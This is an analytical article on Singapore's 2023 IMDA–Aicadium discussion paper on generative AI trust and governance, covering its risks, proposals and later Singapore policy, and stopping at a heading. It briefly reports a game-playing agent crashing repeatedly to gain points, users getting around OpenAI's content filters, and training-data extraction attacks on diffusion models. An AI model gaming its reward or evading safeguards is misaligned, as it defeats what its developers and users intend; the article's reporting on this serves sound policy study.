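# Singapore's 2023 discussion paper "Generative AI: Implications for Trust and Governance"

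## What is the paper, and why did it appear in June 2023?

*Generative AI: Implications for Trust and Governance* is a discussion paper that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, and the company Aicadium published in June 2023. It covers what can go wrong with AI that produces text, images and other content, and what governments and companies might do about it. The paper is about thirty pages long and is meant for senior leaders in government and business. IMDA and Aicadium name six risks and propose action in six areas, but the paper has no legal force. In a disclaimer on the last page, they offer the contents "as is", without any warranty of accuracy, and say they prepared them "over a limited time period". They call their ideas initial steps and acknowledge that in some ways these "are not unique". The paper matters largely because Singapore's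 government built on its ideas in the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024).

IMDA describes itself as having three roles. As "Economic Developer" it helps firms go digital and funds research, as regulator it oversees fields from data and AI to digital infrastructure, and as "Social Leveller" it tries to make sure that nobody is left behind. IMDA presents this combination as a strength because it can consider AI governance together with the economy and society. But it also gives an agency with a say over AI rules the job of helping the AI business grow. That probably explains some of the paper's tone, and perhaps why the chapter on opportunities comes before the chapter on risks.

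Aicadium is a less obvious co-author. It sells industrial computer vision, software that interprets camera images in places such as factories. Temasek, Singapore's state investor, founded it in 2021 to develop AI products with the companies in Temasek's portfolio. One project helps SIA Engineering Company with aircraft maintenance. Temasek has a large stake in AI's success. It wants AI to make up as much as 15% of its portfolio by 2031, according to CNA's *Temasek aims to more than double AI investment portfolio share* (2026).

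Aicadium had a background in AI governance. It had bought BasisAI, which APAC CIOOutlook reported prided itself on building responsible AI systems. BasisAI's co-founder Liu Feng-Yuan moved to Aicadium with the deal. BasisAI was also among the companies that IMDA consulted on its testing toolkit, AI Verify. In June 2023 Liu said in IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say* that Aicadium was committed to developing "third party AI test lab capabilities". One of the paper's proposals is that independent third parties should test AI systems, so Aicadium, one of its two authors, stood to gain from its advice. Temasek has also set up a separate company, Resaro, to do this kind of testing. The proposal may still be sound, and plenty of people with nothing to sell have made it too.

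### What the paper means by generative AI

IMDA and Aicadium explain generative AI by contrasting it with the earlier kind, which they call "discriminative". A discriminative model trained on many photographs labelled "cat" and "dog" learns the boundary between the two classes, so it can label a photograph that was not in its training data. A generative model learns the underlying distribution of the data, which is roughly what pictures of dogs tend to look like and how often their features occur together, so it can produce a picture of a dog that never existed. In statistical notation, the first model estimates P(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x, while the second estimates P(x), the probability of the image itself. Generative systems are much harder to test because, unlike a label, a new picture of a dog has no single right answer to check it against.

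Early generative models were each built for one task. StyleGAN and CycleGAN, for example, learned from a chosen set of images to create or alter pictures. A foundation model, as researchers at Stanford University named it, learns from a very broad body of data and then serves as the base for more specific models and applications. The paper's main example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Users could give such a model a new task by describing it in ordinary language, an ability that its developers had neither trained for nor expected. After introducing both terms, IMDA and Aicadium use "generative AI" for all of these models, though they mostly mean the large general ones.

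"Generative AI: Implications for Trust and Governance" credits the success of generative AI models to powerful hardware, massive datasets, a neural network design called the Transformer, and self-supervision. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting missing pieces of its training data, such as the next word of a sentence, so nobody has to label millions of examples by hand.

Two further techniques turn a foundation model into a product. Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller set of data, which adapts the model to a specialised setting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the answers they preferred more likely. OpenAI made ChatGPT in this way from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. IMDA and Aicadium thought RLHF could help align models with human values, but warned that its drawbacks in accuracy and scalability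 were not yet well understood.

### What Singapore already had

Singapore had used a discussion paper to develop AI governance before. In June 2018 it published one on AI and personal data, which became the basis of the Model AI Governance Framework. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) released the framework's first edition at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019 and the second on 21 January 2020. Singapore's data protection law designates IMDA as the PDPC, so the two are the same body.

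The PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI at scale. It covers four areas: internal governance, the degree of human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with the people affected. In 2023 IMDA and Aicadium summarised it in five principles: transparency, accountability, fairness, explainability and robustness. This is a reasonable summary, but the 2020 text states only two principles: that decision-making with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI solutions should be human-centric. Accountability and robustness appear later in the text, as features of the recommended practice.

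The 2020 framework mostly concerns systems that make decisions about people. It advises, for instance, more caution with an autonomous medical diagnosis than with a product recommendation, because the stakes are higher. The government already knew about generative AI. In the foreword, the minister S Iswaran mentioned GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-3, and its passages "that are difficult to distinguish from human writing". But the framework left legal liability, intellectual property and the wider effects of AI on society for separate study. By 2023 these issues had become hard to put off. For example, when a chatbot built on someone else's model gives harmful advice, liability is among the first questions to arise.

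AI Verify came next, in May 2022. The framework had described good practice for companies, and the toolkit was meant to help them show that they followed it. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) describes technical tests and process checks. In a technical test, software examines the model itself. In a process check, the company provides evidence of its practices, such as a written policy on what it tells customers about its use of AI. The toolkit compiles a report that the company can show to customers or partners. Companies ran the tests and checks on their own systems. The government set no ethical standard for them to meet and did not guarantee that a tested system was safe or free of bias.

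The technical tests covered only three principles (fairness, explainability and robustness) and worked on traditional supervised models, which learn from examples labelled with the right answers. An annex to the 2022 release, MDDI's *Background on Singapore's AI Governance Work* (MDDI is the ministry's present abbreviation), lists the limits. The toolkit handled classification and regression tasks, such as sorting cases into two classes or predicting a number. It worked mainly with data in tables and took models of up to about two gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 would take up about 350 gigabytes. The bigger problem was that a test that compares a model's predictions with known answers does not work for an essay or a drawing.

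### From ChatGPT to the launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT about six months after AI Verify appeared. In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2023), Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, said that a year earlier people might have taken ChatGPT for a dating app. Companies had since begun to build such models into their services. Singapore's guidance mostly concerned automated decisions, and its toolkit could not test these models.

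Pressure also came from abroad. Prominent AI experts were warning of existential risk and calling for controls on the most capable models. The G7 governments took up AI evaluation in May 2023, as did the United States and the European Union in a joint statement on 31 May. IMDA and Aicadium cite that statement, so they were still working on the text a week before it came out. They hoped their ideas would give different jurisdictions a common baseline, and an early paper was more useful for that than a thorough one. This motive is a guess, but it fits the disclaimer's reference to a "limited time period".

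The launch took place on 7 June 2023 at the ATxAI conference, part of the technology event Asia Tech x Singapore. Teo compared safety measures for AI to brakes, seatbelts and airbags, which give road users confidence, and said that effective safeguards would "take time and good research to discover". She then announced that IMDA was opening AI Verify's source code, so that anyone could use and extend it, and that a new body, the AI Verify Foundation, would guide the toolkit's development. She also announced that IMDA and Aicadium were releasing the discussion paper.

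The Foundation is a not-for-profit company wholly owned by IMDA. It began with seven premier members, who were to set its strategic direction: IMDA, Aicadium, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, a copy of IMDA's press release, also reports more than 50 general members, including Adobe, DBS, Meta and Singapore Airlines. Chia (2023), in *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA*, a report for *The Straits Times*, gives a roughly consistent total of at least 60 members. By mid-2026 the Foundation listed Aicadium as a general member, while Resaro, Temasek's testing company, describes itself as a premier member.

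The Foundation was meant to get outsiders to help build tests that IMDA could not build alone. It would bring together a community to work on testing tools and standards, provide a neutral platform for sharing ideas, and persuade more companies to test their systems. According to IMDA's release, the Foundation would also draw on open-source developers to extend AI Verify to generative AI as the science of testing matured. The platform's neutrality is open to question, since a government agency owns it and several of the companies that steer it sell generative AI models. But those companies knew the most about the models, and IMDA plainly wanted their help. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* dates the version that covers generative AI to 29 May 2025, almost two years after the launch.

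The paper complemented the Foundation. IMDA was asking companies to help develop tests for generative AI, and the paper explained to them and to other governments why such tests were needed and what other measures should accompany them. According to the same release, Singapore had no current plans for a general AI law.

### The date and the authors

Sources disagree on the paper's release date. Lai, Lim and colleagues, lawyers at the Singapore firm Allen & Gledhill, give 5 June 2023 in *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)* (2024), as do other legal writers. But Teo told the conference on 7 June that IMDA and Aicadium were releasing the paper "today", and IMDA's press release has the same date. The paper itself gives only the year. A file may have gone online two days early, but the first-hand evidence supports 7 June.

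According to the press release, IMDA and Aicadium wrote the paper together, and the paper names only them as its producers and copyright holders. Lai and colleagues credit the AI Verify Foundation alone, while a footnote in the 2024 framework lists the Foundation as joint publisher with IMDA and Aicadium. The Foundation, which became public the same day as the paper, has the paper on its website, which is probably why it was listed as a publisher. Calling it an author would be misleading, because that would suggest that Google, Microsoft and the Foundation's other members helped write the paper, and nothing in the launch documents indicates that they did.

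## Which risks does the paper identify, and how well have its claims held?

IMDA and Aicadium hold that the concerns of older AI guidance, such as fairness and privacy, still apply to generative AI, and they add six risks that may need new approaches. For most of the six, they explain how the risk arises and cite a few news stories. On privacy they also rely on technical studies, two of which they misreport, but the errors don't undermine their argument.

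### Mistakes and "hallucinations"

Generative models make mistakes that are easy to believe. IMDA and Aicadium explain that ChatGPT models how people use language, which often mirrors the world, but has no deep understanding of how the world works. Their examples include wrong answers to medical questions, invented stories of sexual harassment, and code with security flaws. The answers also come with no measure of uncertainty, so a user cannot easily tell a guess from a well-supported fact.

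They think "hallucination" is a poor word for this because it encourages people to think the model has a mind and perhaps intends to deceive. They prefer "confabulation" or "pastiche", since the model is filling gaps with plausible material. "Confabulation" doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because it is also a psychiatric term for false memories that a person produces without meaning to deceive. It is probably still the better description, because the same gap-filling produces both right and wrong answers.

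IMDA and Aicadium also wrote that such models have trouble with logic, mathematics and common sense. The claim about mathematics is now badly out of date, because AI systems have since proved major open conjectures. A footnote allowed that these abilities might improve, but IMDA and Aicadium's explanation, that a model of language lacks deep understanding, made the weakness sound more permanent than it was.

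The paper's wider warning about convincing mistakes still holds. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, so they are likely to find a step that is plausible but false. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine usually has no similar way to check the answer.

### Privacy and memorisation

A model can memorise individual records from its training data, though people usually expect it to learn only general patterns. IMDA and Aicadium describe how an attacker might query a model to find out whether a certain person's record was in the training data, or to reconstruct the record itself. Even knowing that a record was included can do harm. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with one disease, knowing that someone is in the data reveals their diagnosis.

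*Generative AI: Implications for Trust and Governance* also claims that Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, memorises about twice as much as older generators such as generative adversarial networks (GANs). Its source, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), did find a ratio of about two, but for much smaller models, not Stable Diffusion. The study compared two diffusion models, the type to which Stable Diffusion belongs, with five GANs, all trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small images. Nasr and colleagues generated about a million images from each model and counted the near-copies of training images. The better diffusion model produced 301 and the other 232. The best GAN, StyleGAN-ADA, produced 150, and the other four produced between 49 and 95. The "twice" figure comes from comparing 301 with 150, which is reasonable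 because those two models had the same score for image quality.

A difference in training may explain the gap. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to images and adjusting the model until it can predict the noise, so the model is trained to reconstruct those images. In a GAN, one network generates images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. The generator never receives the real images and learns about them only through the second network's feedback.

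In a separate test of Stable Diffusion, Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different random starting points should give different pictures, so when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a memorised image. To confirm a copy, they measured the distance between the generated image *a* and the training image *b* as √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²/d), where *d* is the number of values that make up an image. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and they counted anything up to 0.15 as a copy. They extracted 94 images by this measure and found another 13 by eye. They give the total as 109, although the two figures add up to 107.

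That is roughly one success for every 3,200 captions, even though they chose the captions most likely to work. Most of the copied images had at least 100 duplicates in the training data, and 58% of the extracted images were photographs of a recognisable person. Nasr and colleagues extracted 23 images from Google's Imagen, a larger model, using only 1,000 captions. They also recovered three of 500 unusual images that appeared just once in Imagen's training data, but none of the 10,000 unusual images they tried with Stable Diffusion. Memorisation varies so much with a model's size, data and length of training that a single ratio for Stable Diffusion and "older" models would mean little, even if someone had measured it.

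The same experiments more strongly support the concern that people in the training data could be identified. A model tends to make smaller errors on images it was trained on. With access to the inner workings of small diffusion models, Nasr and colleagues used this difference to identify 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others, and they found that better models were easier to attack.

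IMDA and Aicadium's second technical claim is that models memorise "nouns, pronouns and numerals" faster than other parts of sentences. The paper they cite, *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022), refers instead to nouns, proper nouns and numerals. This looks like a mistake, but it matters for privacy because proper nouns include people's names, which can identify them in a way that a pronoun such as "she" cannot.

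Tirumala and colleagues trained a language model with 355 million parameters on WikiText-103, which contains about 103 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They labelled the words by part of speech and tracked how many of each kind the model predicted exactly. That number rose noticeably faster for nouns, proper nouns and numerals than for verbs and adjectives. They hypothesise that names and numbers act as labels for particular passages. To test this, they put a unique number before every training passage for a smaller model. It memorised faster, though part of the gain came just from adding the numbers to its vocabulary.

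A token counts as "memorised" here if the model's top guess for it is right when the model is given the preceding training text. This is a weak definition, because the model could guess some tokens correctly without any memory of the passage. Nor does the finding show that a stranger could get the model to produce someone's phone number. The finding holds once "proper nouns" is put back, but it describes which words a model learns first and is only indirectly about leaks.

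IMDA and Aicadium say that people often blame memorisation on overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data, but that there are other explanations. Their caution was justified, because Tirumala and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally memorised more before their performance on new text began to decline. Repetition in the training data does not fully explain memorisation either. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained a new model, the number of copied images fell only from 1,280 to 986.

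Later work has made it easier to attempt to extract training data. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that earlier attacks needed outside help such as captions or access to the training set. A method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025 instead generates images from the model, clusters them, and uses the clusters as stand-in labels to guide the extraction. The claim that generative models reproduce training data therefore stands, although exact copies appear to be rare and unevenly spread.

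IMDA and Aicadium discuss the Samsung leak under the same heading, but it is a different problem. Samsung employees reportedly pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to check it for errors and improve it, and another employee shared a recording of an internal meeting. OpenAI used such material for further training unless users opted out, and IMDA and Aicadium conclude that the information is "now out in the wild". That conclusion goes too far. Samsung had disclosed its secrets to another company, which is serious in itself, but they would reach the public through the model only if a later version memorised them and another user extracted them. IMDA and Aicadium give no evidence that either happened.

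### Disinformation, toxic content and cyber-threats

The third risk is mostly one of scale. IMDA and Aicadium expect generative AI to produce convincing false text, images and video in large quantities, and to make it easier to impersonate people or damage their reputations. Models trained on web data can also repeat the abuse it contains. Filtering it out is difficult because a crude filter that refuses to complete "The Holocaust was…" would block useful history along with hatred.

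The paper's main example of a cyber-threat comes from the security group Check Point Research, whose researchers used generative models to produce every stage of an attack, from the deceptive email to the malicious program. They wrote no code and gave all instructions in plain English. This shows that a person with little technical skill might do the same, but not how often criminals succeed or whether they gain much over the tools they already had. IMDA and Aicadium note that people had found ways around the filters OpenAI had added, and expect "an ongoing battle".

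### Copyright

The fourth risk covers two complaints, that developers train models on copyrighted works collected from the web, and that the models can then imitate an artist's style well enough to compete with the artist. IMDA and Aicadium point out that copyright protects expression but not facts or ideas. Training on facts might therefore be lawful, while imitating a style falls into a grey area.

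*Generative AI: Implications for Trust and Governance* illustrates how image models can copy training data with Stable Diffusion's versions of famous paintings, taken from *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022). Somepalli and colleagues generated images from 9,000 random training captions and searched 12 million training images for matches. About 1.88% of the generated images scored above the similarity threshold beyond which they saw significant copying. In some, only an object or a background came from a training image. The phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced a particular sofa about 20% of the time. When they asked for paintings by about 20 well-known artists, some results reproduced the painting itself, while others kept only the style.

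The two teams counted different things, so the 1.88% figure is compatible with one success in 3,200 captions. Somepalli and colleagues included partial copies, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted only nearly identical whole images. The 1.88% is probably too low, since the search covered only a small part of the training data.

As an example of the dispute over training, IMDA and Aicadium say that the photo agency Getty Images is suing "Stable Diffusion". The defendant is Stability AI, the company behind that model. The English High Court's judgment of 4 November 2025, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), did not settle whether training on copyrighted pictures is lawful. Getty withdrew its claim over training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reported for *Press Gazette*.

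Getty was left with an argument about secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies that someone else may have made. It argued that the model was itself such a copy. Wilkins (2025) explains in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* that the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible can be an "article" under this part of the law. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025). Getty had limited success on trade marks.

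This finding is in tension with the memorisation studies. If a caption can make a model produce a nearly identical copy of a training photograph, the model in some sense contains that photograph. One can reply that the weights hold learned patterns rather than image files, and that researchers recovered only about a hundred images from a model trained on 160 million. Nasr and colleagues left the question open, noting that lawyers and engineers still disagree about whether such models "contain" their training data.

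The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally. Pinsent Masons reports in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* that Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Getty is also suing Stability AI in the United States, where Pinsent Masons says it intends to rely on factual findings from the English case.

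Other courts have gone further against AI companies. In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). In Europe, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model's responses infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. IMDA and Aicadium called the state of the law "an open debate" in 2023, and that description is still fair even though courts have since issued rulings.

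### Bias in later applications

Models pick up the biases of their training data, and for the largest models much of that data comes from the internet. IMDA and Aicadium give several examples from image generators. When a user asked for an "American person", one system lightened the skin of a black man in a picture. Requests for an "African worker" tended to produce people in ragged clothes with primitive tools, while those for a "European worker" tended to produce people who looked happy and affluent. Aicadium also used Stability AI's tool to generate four pictures that repeated gender stereotypes.

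A handful of pictures can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The more distinctive claim is that a company building on a foundation model may inherit a bias it did not create and may not know about. This is plausible, but IMDA and Aicadium offer no study that traces a particular bias from a foundation model into a later product.

### Values, and the difficulty of good instructions

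The sixth risk concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values. Developers have to state an objective in precise terms, and the precise version is often a poor stand-in for what they want. IMDA and Aicadium cite an OpenAI experiment in which a game-playing system crashed over and over because crashing earned extra points. (They write that it did so "purposely", which is the kind of language they advise against in their box on hallucination.)

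An AI assistant's objective has to balance "helpful" against "harmless", which are both hard to define. An assistant that puts too much weight on avoiding harm gives safe but useless answers, while one that puts too much weight on helpfulness may produce something toxic because a user asked for it. The paper reports that training on human feedback had reduced toxicity and invented answers, but that bias remained an open problem. The trade-off has no obvious technical solution because people disagree about where the balance should lie, and this part of the paper has dated very little.

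### What sets generative AI apart

Most of these problems are older than ChatGPT. IMDA and Aicadium give two reasons for adapting policy to generative AI in particular. The first is that companies increasingly build their own models and applications on top of other developers' generative models, so a fault in one model can spread to many products, and it becomes harder to say who is responsible. The second is that generative models produce realistic content at scale and are becoming more capable, including at reasoning. People may find AI-generated material harder to recognise, and developers may find very capable systems harder to control.

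The point about dependence is the strongest reason for a new approach, because a rule aimed only at the company selling a chatbot would miss a fault in the underlying model. The point about ability is hard to reconcile with the earlier remark that these models struggle with logic. On that question, IMDA and Aicadium were more accurate about where the technology was heading than about its limits.

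In a separate box on very powerful AI, IMDA and Aicadium see "hints" of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks). They list the measures that experts worried about existential risk had called for: an oversight agency, regulation of very large and capable models, and control over access to computing power. They accept that guarding against existential risk is important and that someone should monitor the development of very powerful AI, but they limit the paper to making generative AI trustworthy in use, where models already affect trust and safety.

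This choice was defensible for a short paper by an agency with a broad remit, and IMDA and Aicadium are open about making it. But the boundary between present and future harms is less clear than it appears in the box. Badly specified objectives and loss of control are central to many experts' fears about very powerful AI, and IMDA and Aicadium had already raised both as reasons to govern the generative AI of 2023.

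## What does the paper propose, and what can be said against it?

IMDA and Aicadium propose action in six areas: accountability, data use, model development and deployment, assurance and evaluation, safety and alignment research, and generative AI for the public good. They address most of their proposals to governments, many to model developers, and fewer to application deployers, the firms that build models into products. They don't set a deadline, budget or penalty for any of the proposals.

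### Accountability

In ordinary software, people broadly agree that whoever supplies a component is responsible for its faults. IMDA and Aicadium think responsibility is harder to assign with generative AI, because an application is built on someone else's model and an error can come from the way the two interact. They want governments to work out a "shared responsibility framework" with developers, an idea they take from cloud computing. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure each set out which security measures they handle and which they leave to the customer. Typically the provider protects the data centres and the machines, while the customer decides who can log in.

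The comparison with cloud computing is partly apt, since that industry also has a few very large suppliers and many small customers. But a cloud provider can separate its machines from a customer's settings fairly cleanly, whereas IMDA and Aicadium explain why a model and an application are hard to separate. They don't propose a specific division of duties. Even a good one would only set out each party's duties in advance, and it is harder to work out afterwards who caused a particular failure.

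A deployer also needs to know what it is building on. Developers already published "model cards", short documents describing a model, but these were sometimes incomplete. IMDA and Aicadium propose a disclosure standard that works like the nutrition label on food, with four elements:

- the model's capabilities, limitations and test results, including areas of uncertainty
- the datasets used for training
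- the safeguards already built into the model
- its intended and restricted uses

"Generative AI: Implications for Trust and Governance" accepts that developers have trade secrets to protect, so its proposed label for AI models would have to leave some things out. A bigger difficulty is that developers in 2023 each chose their own benchmarks, whereas food labels are useful because everyone measures sugar in the same way. A buyer could not have compared two models by reading their labels.

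The accountability proposals also cover AI-generated content. Developers and deployers should build in ways to mark it, such as the C2PA standard, which attaches a cryptographically signed record of origin to a file. Social media platforms and broadcasters should label the AI content they detect and act quickly when it is harmful. TikTok and Google had already begun labelling. These measures work best when people aren't trying to deceive. Someone faking a video can pick a tool that adds no mark, so platforms would have to detect the fake themselves, and IMDA and Aicadium give no evidence of how well platforms' detection worked.

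### Data use

IMDA and Aicadium ask developers to disclose what type of data they trained on, which is less demanding than asking for a full list. They address most of their other requests to governments, because the law was unclear in two places.

One unresolved issue is privacy. Under Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act, an organisation may collect and use personal information from the public internet without consent, as long as the collection and use are reasonable. IMDA and Aicadium say nobody had yet established whether scraping the internet for training data is reasonable, and they see a similar doubt under the EU's data protection law. IMDA could have offered a view, since it is also Singapore's data protection regulator. The Personal Data Protection Commission was still consulting on the subject in July 2026, when the software trade group ACT responded in *PDPC Consultation on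 Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026).

IMDA and Aicadium treat copyright in training data separately from copyright in a model's output. They note in a footnote that Singapore, the UK and the EU have specific provisions for data mining or "computational data analysis", which support the processing of copyrighted works to develop models. Elsewhere developers may have to rely on fair use. The law on output was less clear, and the exceptions for training do not settle whether an artist can object to imitations of her style.

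IMDA and Aicadium want governments to interpret existing law in a "transparent and facilitative manner, while providing guardrails". They suggest guidelines that might let people correct false personal information in a model's output, or have developers disclose their use of copyrighted material. The word "facilitative" implies that governments should resolve doubts in a way that lets training continue, while an artist or a newspaper might want those doubts resolved against training.

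"Generative AI: Implications for Trust and Governance" accepts that nobody can remove bias completely, and divides the work of reducing it between developers and deployers. Developers should choose training data more selectively, while deployers can have the model retrieve information from a trusted source, such as the firm's own records, when it answers. The paper also suggests that organisations build more of these sources together.

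### Testing, inside and outside the company

The third and fourth areas both concern testing. IMDA and Aicadium ask developers to be open about how they build and test their models, and to monitor performance together with deployers. They call the development of standard measures and tools a "no-regrets move" for governments, meaning one that would be worthwhile whatever they later decide about regulation. They sort the possible measures into three groups:

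| Group | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Model safety | Fairness, explainability and robustness, plus specific harms such as memorisation, copyright problems and toxic output |
| Performance | Particular tasks, such as summarising or retrieving information, and uses that matter most to consumers |
| Efficiency and sustainability | The energy cost and carbon emissions of training |

This is a sensible list of things to measure, but IMDA and Aicadium set no pass marks. They also don't explain how to weigh the groups against each other, for example when a safer model uses more energy.

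The paper also recommends that independent third parties test AI systems, since an outsider may find flaws that the developer missed and customers have more reason to trust the results. No single body could write tests for every use, so the paper proposes involving open-source developers and borrowing methods from cybersecurity. These include red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The paper suggests that AI testing could eventually resemble the testing and monitoring of drugs. That comparison goes further than the rest of its advice, because drug companies run trials knowing that regulators can keep an untested drug off the market, and the paper would give no one that power over an AI model.

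### Research and the public good

IMDA and Aicadium say that research on safety and alignment lags behind the development of generative AI, and they want governments to invest in this research so that people's ability to control these systems keeps pace. The research areas they name are interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its output), controllability (keeping it within acceptable bounds) and robustness against failures and attacks. They also argue for research centres in Asia and elsewhere, to complement the work in the United States and Europe with other safety priorities and ethical norms.

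The sixth area is the broadest and the most concerned with adoption. IMDA and Aicadium say governments should teach the public to use generative AI safely, because people were already treating chatbots as search engines without checking the answers, and some had formed unhealthy attachments to them. Governments should also train workers, show smaller companies how AI might help their business, and consider providing shared infrastructure for building and testing applications. IMDA and Aicadium say all this should ultimately be judged by the safety of the people who use AI and its effect on them, but they leave governments to develop ways of measuring that effect.

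### An illustration: a chatbot gives a dangerous answer

Suppose a small firm sells cleaning products online and builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. A customer asks whether she can mix two products, one containing bleach and the other acid, and the chatbot tells her she can. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and she ends up in hospital.

If everyone had followed the proposals, the developer would have published a label before the firm chose the model. The label might have warned that the model sometimes invents safety advice, and restricted its use for questions about chemicals. The firm would have read the label, tried the chatbot on awkward questions, and connected it to the safety sheets for its own products. It might also have hired an independent tester. IMDA, the regulator, would have helped developers agree on the division of duties, the label and the tests,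 and given small firms guidance on using them. After the accident, the firm and the developer would have looked for the cause together.

The proposals don't settle who pays the hospital bill. IMDA and Aicadium call the allocation of responsibility and liability "a complex topic" and offer the shared framework only as a first step. If the firm ignored a clear warning, it looks careless. If the developer knew of the weakness and left it off the label, the case against the developer is stronger. The hardest case is when both followed all the proposals and the model still gave the wrong answer.

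In May 2026 Cai Yinzhou, a member of Singapore's Parliament, asked whether the government had considered harms that remain after reasonable precautions, and whether it might introduce strict liability, under which someone pays even without being at fault. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2026), replied that the courts could apply existing principles of tort and contract law, and that it would keep studying whether there were gaps. A customer who sues for negligence generally has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. In the hardest case she might therefore win nothing from the developer, and her claim against the firm could depend on the terms of sale.

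### The case for waiting on regulation

By June 2023 governments were discussing controls on model development, including limits on access to open-source models. IMDA and Aicadium accept that a legislature could pass such controls, but doubt the controls would work yet. A government would first need more capacity, as well as technical tools and standards to check whether companies complied. They also think existing laws, such as data protection and sector-specific rules, might cover much of the problem if governments updated them, especially where the harm comes from how someone uses a model. They warn that overly strict rules on open-source models could hinder collaboration and access.

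The point about capacity is persuasive for a rule that a model must pass a safety test, because that rule can't work without a good test, but it is much less persuasive for simpler duties. A government doesn't need a mature science of evaluation to make a company report a serious accident or tell customers that they are talking to a machine. In July 2023, for example, China issued binding measures that required providers to label certain AI-generated content. Waiting also gives companies less reason to pay for tests and standards, since no law requires them.

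The argument from existing law is sound but limited. Fraud is still illegal when a chatbot writes the message, but existing laws mostly apply to the person or firm using the AI, not to the developer of a faulty model.

IMDA and Aicadium recognise that open-sourcing a model involves a trade-off. They note that developers can release a model in several ways between fully closed and fully open, each with benefits and drawbacks, and say that governments should consider which suits the context.

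### Singapore's position since 2023

Lee Wan Sie, IMDA's director for trusted AI and data, took the same position in CNBC's *Singapore is not looking to regulate A.I. just yet*, saying, "We are currently not looking at regulating AI." She said the government wanted to learn how companies used AI before deciding whether to do more, and that a regulator has to know how to enforce a rule before making one. A month later, when a member of Parliament asked about a new body to regulate AI, the ministry replied that it could not adopt "a one-size-fits-all approach" or anticipate every risk (MCI, 2023). Teo still had no immediate plans for an overarching law in 2024, according to Magzter's *Singapore's Twin Engine Approach to AI Regulation*.

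MDDI gave much the same reasoning in February 2026, almost three years after IMDA and Aicadium did. When Cai asked about compulsory content filters and watermarks, MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing" and that policy would follow as they matured. It gave a similar answer in August about labelling AI-generated content.

But by May 2026 the government had become more open to legislation. Its *NAIS update* that month, a revision of the national AI strategy, included "assessing the need for horizontal AI legislation", meaning a law covering AI in all sectors. The government promised not to hesitate to legislate "where necessary and effective", but defended voluntary frameworks as a way to test its assumptions first.

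Alex Yeo, another member of Parliament, asked what would make regulation necessary. The ministry, MDDI, replied on 7 July 2026 that it would depend on how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. These considerations are reasonable, but without thresholds, a company could not use them to predict when a rule would come. The ministry's examples of existing law included the Workplace Fairness Act, which it described as "upcoming". Yeo also asked whether the government would require human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, and the ministry made no commitment.

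Singapore does have binding law on some uses of AI, such as an act that prohibits certain digitally manipulated content about election candidates. But Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026) confirmed that the country still had no comprehensive AI statute in July 2026. In October, Teo said that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). The following month, Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the government would work with industry and build on emerging standards, as AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported. She said it would also assess whether a national registry of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) might eventually be needed.

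### Voluntary measures bind no one

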